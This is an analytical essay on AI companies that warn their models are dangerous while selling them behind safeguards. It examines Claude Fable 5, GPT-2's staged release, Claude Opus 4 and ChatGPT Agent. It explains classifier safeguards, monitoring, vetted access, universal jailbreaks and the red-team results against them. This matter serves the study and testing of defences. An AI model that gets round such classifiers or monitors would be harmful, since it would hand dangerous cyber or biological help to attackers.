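# Warning that an AI model is dangerous while selling it: credibility and the burden of proof

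## The two claims and what it takes to hold both

Some AI developers say their model has a capability dangerous enough to need controls like those on weapons, such as licences, export restrictions, checks on buyers, and a government's power to block a sale. They also sell that model, with safeguards (any measures that stop users from getting dangerous help from it). Critics dispute either the logic of this position (whether a model can be that dangerous and still be safe enough to sell with safeguards) or its honesty (whether anyone should believe a warning from the company that profits from what it warns about).

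A clear case is Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The AI company put the model on general sale while stating that, without safeguards, its abilities in areas like cybersecurity "could be misused to cause serious damage". A day later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which argued that government should block or reverse the release of any leading model that fails safety tests. Amodei compared AI to aircraft, cars and drugs, which companies sell under state supervision. He reserved the comparison with "weaponizable nuclear materials" for a stage that AI may reach later. He was therefore asking for one element of arms control, the power to stop a sale, but not yet for the rest. Anthropic has continued the practice. Its *System Card* (2026) for the successor models, dated September 1, describes one model released in two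 forms with different levels of safeguards.

### How a company sells a model behind safeguards

The innermost safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests, for instance by teaching it to follow a written set of principles. Users can often get round this with unusual wording, so developers add outer layers.

Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of them, one that checks the user's request and one that checks the answer as the model produces it. The developer writes down which content is permitted and which is forbidden, generates many artificial examples from that document, and trains both classifiers on them. Covering a new threat therefore requires a new rule and some retraining. Running these checks on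 every conversation takes computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that uses less by running the more demanding check only on flagged content. It also evaluates an answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer in disguised language can look harmless on its own.

Every classifier makes mistakes, and its developer chooses which kind it makes more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains this choice with what the company calls a safety margin, which means setting the classifier to block many requests that are probably harmless so that only those that look very clearly safe get through. Much of the difficulty comes from dual use, because the same help can serve protection and attack. A company that asks a model to find flaws in its own software is making the same request an attacker would. A wide margin therefore annoys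 legitimate customers, but it also means that a trick that gets past the classifier may reach only harmless material.

Monitoring works after the event. The developer keeps records of use, looks for patterns that no single request would reveal, and bans accounts. For Fable 5 and models of similar capability, Anthropic requires that it be able to keep all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sketches a fuller version for a hypothetical developer. This developer checks customers' identities, reports the worst cases to the police, pays for reports of bypasses (buying them on black markets if the price is low enough) and retrains its defences every 24 hours.

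Finally, vetted access means supplying a product only to customers whose identity and purpose the company has checked. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels. In the company's own demonstration, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for a publicly known vulnerability, but the same model wrote one for an approved defender. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to a smaller group under stronger verification, went on to break into a test service. OpenAI says GPT-5.5-Cyber is meant to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable, so the three products differ mostly in their safeguards.

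A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. It is narrow if it unlocks one behaviour and universal if it unlocks a whole class. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak strictly, as a procedure that takes trivial effort to apply and rewrites any question so that the model answers as it would without safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Finding them is getting harder, at least for some models and some kinds of request. AISI measured a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them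 slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. A seller who says this concedes that its safeguards will sometimes fail, and is making a claim about how much they will fail and for how long.

### When the two claims are consistent

A developer can say without contradiction that a capability is dangerous if anyone can use it and that it can be released behind a safeguard, because the second claim is about the capability with the safeguard in place. Both claims hold only if the safeguard brings the risk below some stated limit.

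Developers have had rules like this for several years. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place or delay the release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels".

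Suppose 1,000 people a year want to use a model for an attack. The model would give real help to 200 of them without safeguards and to 2 with them. Whether the developer is right to say both that the model is dangerous and that it is safe enough to sell depends on how many people society can tolerate getting that help.

| Tolerable number | "The bare model is too dangerous" (200) | "The guarded model is safe to sell" (2) |
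|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false |
| 20 | true | true |
| 300 | false | true |

Both claims hold for any limit from 2 up to just under 200. The range is this wide only because the safeguard in the example is very good. If the safeguard let 150 people through, both claims would hold only for limits from 150 up to just under 200. The danger claim makes the release claim harder to defend. With a limit of 20, a safeguard must stop 90% of the 200 people the bare model would help. If the bare model helped all 1,000, the safeguard would have to stop 98%. The more alarming the warning, the better the safeguard has to be, so the case for release depends more on the safeguard.

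Clymer and colleagues give the argument a formal version, which they call a safety case: a structured argument, with evidence attached to each step, that risk stays below a threshold T. Their estimate of risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) is the distribution of time that attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer computes R with no assistant on the market and again with the guarded assistant, and the difference is the risk that the product adds. The safeguard enters through time. A team of paid testers tries to extract a set of harmful answers, and the developer records how long each answer took. An attacker facing the guarded model reaches the same chance of success as one facing the bare model, only later, by the number of hours spent on evasion. On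 this account the 198 people whom the safeguard stops in the invented example could still get what they want. They give up first.

That is why one shared universal jailbreak does so much damage. It cuts the evasion time to almost nothing for everyone who hears of it, and the number of attackers who gain help in a year climbs from 2 back towards 200. How far it climbs depends on how quickly the developer notices. Suppose attempts come evenly through the year and the jailbreak works for everyone for a tenth of it, about five weeks. Then 100 attackers face what is in effect the bare model, and 20 of them gain help. About 2 of the other 900 also do, so the total is 22, just over a limit of 20. If the developer had closed the gap in half the time, the total would have been 12, though closing it does not take back answers the model has already given.

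Clymer and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind, with example values, in which all safeguards suddenly fail. Risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that corrects the problem within one month stays below it. The result assumes that the attackers are novices who need weeks or months of help, as they might with a biological weapon. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month is too slow where a jailbreak could lead to large-scale harm within days, and they leave such fast threats as an unsolved problem. They also describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Some cyberattacks are this fast, which is awkward because developers' loudest recent warnings have been about cybersecurity.

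### Setting the limit: marginal risk

The tolerable number in the example was an assumption. A developer can set an absolute limit, such as a maximum number of expected deaths or amount of damage per year, or it can use marginal risk, the risk a product adds beyond what people can already do with other available tools. If 150 of the 200 attackers could have got the same help from another company's model, the bare model's marginal figure is 50.

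The idea became prominent in the debate over open models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed six steps for assessing added risk, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists: specify the threat, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, present evidence of the added risk, consider how hard it is to defend against, and state the uncertainties. As its inventors acknowledge, the procedure cannot by itself settle whether to release a model, because it offers no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of releasing the model or the downsides of withholding it.

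*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is cheap and accessible elsewhere. But it points out that a comparison on release day does not settle how much harm will follow later, because better reasoning makes a jailbroken model more useful and later modification can weaken its protections.

Anthropic has moved some way from an absolute limit on risk. Version 3 of its scaling policy, from February 2026, explains that the previous version committed the company to reducing its own models' absolute risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic changed this commitment because the overall risk depends on several developers. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company now promises regular reports that assess both overall and marginal risk and give its reasons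 for deploying. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* defended Fable 5 in relative terms, saying its safeguards made the risks "comparable to the risks of existing models".

A fair argument for the relative measure is that if a rival already sells the same capability, one company's abstention protects nobody. But a baseline made of competitors' products rises with each release, so a series of launches that each add a little risk can together add a lot. The relative measure also weakens the seller's own warning, because if most of what a bare model can do is available elsewhere, the model adds little danger. The consistency argument no longer covers a developer that uses total risk when it warns and marginal risk when it sells.

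### Three burdens of proof

Whoever bears a burden of proof must produce evidence, and loses the dispute if that evidence falls short. Arguments over guarded models tend to treat three such burdens as one.

One burden is showing that the product is safe before sale. The manufacturer bears it for aircraft, Amodei's favoured comparison. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published alongside the essay, divides it. Developers would have to test their models for a fixed list of catastrophic risks, publish the results and hire an independent evaluator. A government agency could then act if the developer skipped those steps, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked time or access, or if either's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". Under one option, the agency could not act on its own view of the risk,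 and under another, it would have to go to court. If both options were adopted, the developer would produce the evidence but the state would have to prove the violation, so a model would stay on sale after an inconclusive evaluation. That burden on the developer is lighter than the aircraft comparison suggests, but heavier than the one in a proposal OpenAI had published eight days earlier. Under that proposal, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes, the evaluator cannot block deployment.

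Once the product is on sale and somebody gets past a safeguard, someone has to show how serious the bypass is. A single successful trick is compatible with a narrow jailbreak that matters little and with the visible edge of a universal one. Anthropic observed in June 2026 that the industry had no agreed scale for this, and that governments consequently had no agreed standard for when to act. With partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google it began drafting one. The draft, which Anthropic published after Fable 5 returned to the market in July, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) and scores a jailbreak on four things:

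- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already at hand;
- how many different kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could come by it.

If the first score is zero, the others are not considered. This applies the idea of marginal risk, which Anthropic illustrates with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would rate as severe, because the example assumes nothing else could have found it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

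The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and engineers have long scored software vulnerabilities in a similar way. But the scale favours whoever has the most models to test and the most staff to test them. An outside researcher can show that a jailbreak works. It takes more effort to show that no other product could have given the same help, or that the jailbreak extends to twenty other kinds of attack, and the developer is better placed to do this. One protection against a convenient result is that, under the draft, judgement can raise a jailbreak's level above its calculated score but cannot lower it.

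Testing takes days or weeks, and during that time nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. Whether it stays on sale has to be decided by a rule set in advance, because the evidence is still missing. Clymer and colleagues' one-month window leaves the product available while the developer works. The Advanced AI Framework allows the opposite where a catastrophe is imminent, with temporary restrictions that lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force Fable 5 off the market before the detailed testing took place.

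Suspending the model by default would take it away from people who use it to repair software, while waiting would expose everyone to whatever the bypass unlocks. A sensible rule would weigh the chance that the bypass is universal, and the harm it could do per day, against the daily losses from switching the product off. The developer's own danger claim affects this comparison, because a public warning that the model could cause serious damage without its safeguard is the best argument for suspending it when that safeguard is in doubt.

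### Why people may disbelieve a consistent warning

A developer can satisfy everything above and still persuade no one, because listeners cannot inspect the model and have to judge the claims by the developer's behaviour. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper, describes the general problem that people cannot credibly convey what only they know when others can see that they have a reason to misrepresent it.

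Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much this matters. In this example, again with invented numbers, an observer thinks a given model has a 20% chance of being dangerous and expects the developer to warn 90% of the time when a model is dangerous. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 180 of those come with a warning. If the developer would also warn 60% of the time when a model is harmless, the 800 harmless models produce 480 false warnings. Only 180 of the 660 warnings are true, so hearing one raises the observer's belief from 20% to about 27%. If the developer would warn just 10% of the time when a model is harmless, there are 80 false warnings, 180 of the 260 warnings are true, and the belief rises to about 69%. The same warning is stronger evidence in the second case because the observer thinks the company would be less likely to issue it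 if the model were harmless.

Selling the product affects whether people believe the warning. A carmaker loses sales by announcing that its brakes fail, so buyers believe it. But when an AI company announces that its model finds and exploits software flaws better than nearly all human experts, it is also describing something customers would pay for. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposals would bring new accusations that the company was using frightening scenarios as marketing, or seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. A credibility cost is the loss of belief that follows when a speaker's conduct seems to contradict their words, and a developer can incur one even while telling the truth.

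The remedy in the literature is a costly signal. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that would harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backed down. One type, called tying hands, is a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. Anthropic's scaling policy was such a commitment, but by GovAI's account the new version is less binding. The company describes some of its safety goals as involving no hard commitments, though it says that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it.

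A sacrifice is evidence that a company believes its own warning only if a company that did not believe the warning would refuse to make it. Keeping a finished model from paying customers meets that test fairly well. Classifiers that irritate users meet it to a lesser degree, as does the 30-day retention rule, which Anthropic says carries real costs with its customers. Calls for regulation are harder to interpret, because a rule that costs a big company something may cost its rivals more. Anthropic's proposal weakens the suspicion that it seeks such an advantage, because small competitors would be exempt, but does not remove it, because large ones would still be covered. The obligations would apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

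All these costs are evidence that the company believes in the danger, but they are little evidence that the safeguard works. A seller has a commercial reason to call its safeguards strong whether or not they are, so an observer should give that assurance less weight than the results of testers with no commercial stake. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that a lack of proof has a wider consequence: as long as developers and states cannot prove to one another that their work is unthreatening, they will cut corners on safety for fear of being overtaken.

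Critics of these releases often mix the charge that the warning is exaggerated with the charge that the release is reckless. In the invented example, the warning is exaggerated if the bare model's figure is really below the tolerable number, and the release is reckless if the guarded model's figure is above it. The guarded model cannot be more dangerous than the bare one, so the two charges cannot both be fully right for the same model, kind of harm and limit.

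Milder versions of the two charges, exaggeration and recklessness, can both be true. Suppose a model should be released only if it would help no more than 20 attackers. The company says its model would help 200 without safeguards and 2 with them, but the real numbers are 60 and 30. The company has then overstated both the danger and the protection, and it should not have released the model, because 30 is over the limit. Critics can also be right about different things. For instance, a warning about biology may be inflated while the protection against cyberattacks is thin. Each charge needs different evidence. To check for exaggeration, testers compare the model without safeguards to the other tools an attacker could use. To check for recklessness, they test the model with safeguards against people who are trying to break it.

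## GPT-2, 2019: withheld as dangerous, then published in full

Critics of the 2026 warnings often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, withheld over fears of misuse, and published in full nine months later. GPT-2 continued any text a user gave it, predicting one word after another, and at its best could write a page of plausible prose. OpenAI was then a non-profit research group and was not selling the model, so the case does not test whether a company can warn about a product and sell it without contradicting itself. It is relevant to credibility because many people remember the warning as a false alarm.

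### What OpenAI said

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 14, 2019) gave "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as the reason for not releasing the trained model. OpenAI published a much smaller version and a technical paper, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights (the learned numbers that make a model work). It named four misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing. These are much less severe than the cyberattacks and biological weapons of later warnings, and OpenAI asked governments only to monitor the technology and measure its progress.

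OpenAI's announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", or even the word "dangerous". OpenAI called its decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time for discussion. The next day, the Independent ran an article by Cockburn (2019) under the headline *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, which attributed the phrase to OpenAI. The headline reflected OpenAI's concern but left out its uncertainty. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later called a headline of this kind overwrought.

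OpenAI contributed to this. It had shown the large model to selected journalists. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained in a tweet reproduced by The Next Web that no researcher he knew of had seen it, and concluded that OpenAI had hyped the story on purpose. The announcement also ended with an invitation to apply for jobs.

### Nine months of staged release

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. The plan to publish larger and larger versions, which it called staged release, appeared in an update in May. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. (OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million and later corrected them.)

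| 2019 | Parameters released | Share of full model | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Misuse of the full model is a concern |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups have replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

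Some of the evidence that emerged during those months weighed against release. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had chosen among the model's samples. In August OpenAI wrote that results like this made it more cautious. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute then showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

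OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. If one article in 100 were synthetic and the detector also misjudged 5% of the human-written ones, about five in six of the articles it flagged would be human-written.

When OpenAI published the full model in November, it had confirmed that people could misuse GPT-2 but reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far." It added that it could not know of every threat.

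OpenAI also compared the full model with the versions it had already released. In another Cornell survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only 0.19 above the 774-million-parameter version, and OpenAI said the small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. The full model scored 0.84 above the version published in May. The comparison with the 774-million-parameter version was fair because that model was already public, but OpenAI's own releases, not a competitor's, had raised the baseline.

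### The replications

Staged release works only if nobody else builds the same model and publishes it. In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the largest version of GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he promised to publish it on July 1 unless someone showed him a convincing reason not to. He did not publish it on that date, and in August OpenAI reported that nobody had yet publicly released a model of that size.

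Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of GPT-2 between OpenAI's August and November releases. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, reports that neither student had worked on language models before. They rebuilt the training data from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and they adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Google provided the computing, worth about $50,000. Their model scored close to OpenAI's on most of the tests they ran. They argued that if two beginners could do this, an overwhelming number of other people could too, and that defenders needed large models to detect the text such models produce.

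The argument is a good objection to trying to keep GPT-2 scarce for years, but a weaker one to delaying its release by some months. Even with $50,000 of free computing and another team's code, the students did not release their model until half a year after the announcement. In his doctoral thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which includes interviews with many of the people involved, Toby Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that a malicious actor would have had to wait four to seven months to download something comparable to the full model. Several groups followed OpenAI's example for a time, including the Grover team, which withheld its largest model until September but gave it to researchers who asked by email.

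Withholding the model may also have encouraged people to copy it. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into a myth, which made replicating it more attractive to someone like him. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported that the students' replacement for OpenAI's training data was still being downloaded close to 500,000 times a month.

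### What researchers objected to

Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was making a fuss about ordinary progress. One joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points, "so it's dangerous now". Others thought the delay was futile. An assistant professor at New York University expected that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the work within a month or two. Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author, thought the delay did harm because it kept the large model from the people who would have to build defences against it. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an open letter in the AI magazine The Gradient, urged publication. The magazine also ran *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which defended withholding the model on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to make.

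Critics also accused OpenAI of hype. Shevlane explains that this charge was hard to avoid because a capability has to be new and powerful to create a new risk, and those same qualities earn scientific credit. A lab that announces the risk therefore also seems to be claiming the credit.

OpenAI replied that the field would one day have to decide what not to publish, and should practise before the stakes were high. A senior member of the organisation told Shevlane that staff withheld the model partly because of possible misuse and partly as "a symbolic thing", to take a stance against the default. He also recalled that a Google blog post had mentioned generating long, realistic articles, and that OpenAI wanted to frame the subject before others did.

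These motives are respectable, but they make the warning weaker evidence of danger, because a developer that withholds models partly for practice will withhold some harmless ones. OpenAI did call its decision an experiment, which would have protected its credibility later if the headlines had mentioned it.

### How people have used the case since

MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI's own review in August 2019 judged staged release worth repeating, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommend it. The same paper describes a staged release that went badly in 2022, when Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and the weights leaked 12 days later.

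Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, reviewed the case after five years in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that all the misuses OpenAI had listed had happened, but mostly with far better systems that came out much later, and that they had mattered less than he had expected. He thought OpenAI had run too few experiments to support its list. He also concluded that people should be very wary of using imagined future risks to justify licensing AI developers. Two years later, Anthropic's chief executive asked for the government to have the power to block releases.

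In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributed the company's handling of GPT-2 to its earlier belief that transformative AI would arrive in one sudden jump, which had led it to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later headed policy research at OpenAI, disputed this. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, he said that no such belief lay behind the decision and that the incremental release anticipated OpenAI's current practice. He objected most to what he saw as the implication that anyone with a concern would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before a company acted on it.

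Brundage is right that the 2019 announcement contains nothing about a sudden jump, but he somewhat overstates the continuity, since OpenAI did not set out the staged release plan until May.

By 2026 the case had become part of the argument over Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* described GPT-2 as the last model a major developer had withheld as too dangerous for the public. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei had all signed the 2019 announcement before they went to Anthropic, and he accused the company of playing the media again. Marcus is right about the overlap, which is some evidence of how readily these people issue warnings, but not of what a model seven years newer can do.

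### Does crying wolf work the way people think?

This use of GPT-2 rests on the idea that a false warning makes people ignore the next one. Weather services offer the best evidence, because they issue thousands of warnings and people soon learn whether the storm came. About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across areas with different shares of false warnings. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. The data do not show whether the people hurt or killed had ignored a warning.

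Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether that person would take protective action. Respondents' guesses about that share were unrelated to the local record, and those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to say they would take shelter. What people say in a survey may differ from what they do during an actual warning.

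A laboratory experiment falls between the two. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a system that raised more or fewer false alarms. People followed the advice less when false alarms were frequent, but slightly lowering the rate made no significant difference. Telling them the probability of frost improved their trust in the advice and their decisions.

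Repeated false alarms probably do some damage, then, but one false alarm in 2019 should do little by itself. These findings apply only partly to AI. A weather service has nothing to sell, so the tornado studies never measured the distrust that a developer's commercial interest creates. Someone who hears a siren also has only minutes to decide and loses little by sheltering, whereas a legislator can ask for test results and may have to impose large costs on an industry. The survey's finding that people do not know the true record may apply best. If reputations for false alarms rest on impressions, a memorable headline could hurt the credibility of OpenAI and its former staff more than the hedged announcement it reported.

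### A false alarm or an untested precaution

OpenAI was concerned that people might misuse the full GPT-2 model if it were freely available. It withheld the model from February until the autumn of 2019, so the absence of harm in those months could not show that the concern was mistaken.

After November anyone could download the full model without safeguards, which partly tested the concern about its dangers. Clark's account suggests that GPT-2 did little damage. That is strong evidence against the headline's claim that the model was plainly too dangerous to publish, but weaker evidence against the decision to wait, because by November researchers had spent months studying the smaller versions and rival models had made the full one less unusual.

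A precaution can also be right when the danger turns out not to exist. Suppose a developer sees a 10% chance that releasing a model immediately will cause $100 million of damage, and a delay that would reveal the problem costs $2 million. The expected damage is $10 million, so the developer should wait, even though nine times in ten there will be no problem to find. Critics who count each of those nine delays as a false alarm are demanding a certainty that no developer has before release.

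The same reasoning can keep a developer from ever being proved wrong, since the developer can call any failed warning a precaution. The remedy is to state in advance what evidence would end the delay. In May 2019 OpenAI listed the factors it was considering, including ease of use, the likelihood of replication and signs of actual misuse, but set no threshold for any of them. Outsiders could not have told from that list whether the full model would be released in November, or what finding would have prevented its release.

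## Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent, 2025: sold under safeguards because danger could not be ruled out

In 2019 OpenAI held GPT-2 back because it had doubts about the model. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI could not rule out a much worse danger, that their new models might help an untrained person make a biological weapon, but both companies put them on sale at once with safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, and in July OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out long tasks for its user. The companies had released earlier models because they judged them incapable of giving that kind of help, but the case for releasing these two depended on the safeguards.

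### The rule and its wording

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules the company wrote for itself, sorts protections into AI Safety Levels (ASL). A model needs ASL-3 protections if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also needs them if Anthropic has not established that the model falls well short of that threshold.

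Opus 4 fell under the second condition. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that "we could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" and calls the activation precautionary. The company was still testing and said it might return the model to ASL-2 if the results allowed. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside Opus 4, stayed at ASL-2.

OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, which rates a model "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gave ChatGPT Agent that rating, which no OpenAI product had received before. The company wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the definition, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". It argued that earlier models had come close to the threshold, and that several improvements,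 each too small to matter alone, could together put a model over it.

Each company said it did not know whether its model could help a novice build a weapon, and that it would act as though the model could.

### The tests behind the claims

Anthropic reported that Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor on tasks that stand in for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. The company also ran trials in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon with and without the model, and they did notably better with it.

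OpenAI published more numbers. For most of these tests, it used a version of the model without refusal training, to measure what the model could do when it didn't refuse requests.

| Test | Result for ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|
| 350 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments | Above the human average of 40%, but no better than earlier models |
| 108 questions on finding errors in laboratory protocols | Best of the models compared, but below the median expert's 42% |
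| Questions on know-how that specialists rarely write down | Above 63%, which four in five experts did not beat, but below the 80% that experts reached by consensus |
| 10 hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3 |

Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with the unrestricted model. They thought it could cut days of research to minutes for someone with laboratory experience, but they found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back months. A separate group of specialists saw no significant help with designing new threats.

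These results do not show whether the model was dangerous. Written tests had been useful for ruling out danger while models did badly on them, but by 2025 models no longer did badly, and this one matched or beat many experts.

### Who has to prove what

The rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must either show that the danger is absent or install safeguards. This is stricter than waiting for proof of harm. But a developer that cannot show the danger is absent loses less than a drug company would in the same position, because the developer can still sell its product with safeguards.

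The sale then depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, and both companies decided that themselves. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommended the "High" treatment and then found that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. Anthropic wrote its own standard, which required the company to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that people could reasonably read this requirement in several ways. Anthropic took it to mean placing significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and judged that it had met the standard on that reading. It rejected stricter readings, which would have required it to block every path or stop every attempt, as out of proportion to their benefits.

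Anthropic did not set a numerical limit because nobody has real-world statistics on AI-assisted biological attacks, and it wrote that it could not put a confident figure on the risk. It was stricter than it had to be in choosing a baseline. It measured added harm against the tools attackers had in 2023, so the baseline would not rise each time a competitor released a stronger model.

Anthropic also forecast that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. Outsiders can partly check this forecast. Anthropic considered that frequency acceptable because it assumed a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and would keep losing access as the company closed each gap. Clymer and colleagues relied on the same assumption in their simulation. However, a patient attacker could save up questions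 for the days when a jailbreak worked. Anthropic acknowledged that someone might quickly get a useful plan and carry it out without further help, and that its protection against such cases was weaker.

### What outside testers found

Before the release, Anthropic had invited the public to attack an earlier version of its classifiers, using eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. The answers they got were usually less detailed than those from an unguarded model. The classifiers Anthropic released were smaller and meant to block fewer harmless requests, so the company warned that they might be easier to beat. In automated tests, though, the release version stopped 98.3% of a set of earlier attacks, compared with 93.1% for the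 version it replaced.

Anthropic tried to respond quickly to the jailbreaks that remained. When it retrained a classifier on variations of known attacks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Retraining and checking took a few hours, though deploying the new version could take days. On one set of difficult but harmless biology questions, the share blocked by mistake rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. At first, these classifiers covered only biological weapons, and only narrowly. Fable 5's block on biology a year later was wider.

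In an experiment relevant to both the danger and the safeguard, Anthropic divided 24 people with technical backgrounds but no biology experience into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to obtain a virus. The group with an unguarded model did significantly better than the group with only the internet. The third group, which had a guarded model and a jailbreak made by an expert, did about as well as the internet group. Groups this small could reveal only a large difference, and Anthropic cautioned that other jailbreaks might reduce the quality of the answers less.

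OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access, along with internal material that an ordinary attacker would not have. The institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI patched them all. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours and found three weaknesses that let attackers past some but not all of the defences. It warned that the system depended heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning, which could become a single point of failure, but concluded that ChatGPT Agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than other models it had tested in a comparable way. Sixteen testers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal danger thresholds. OpenAI says it fixed each of these or decided on review that the content was permissible.

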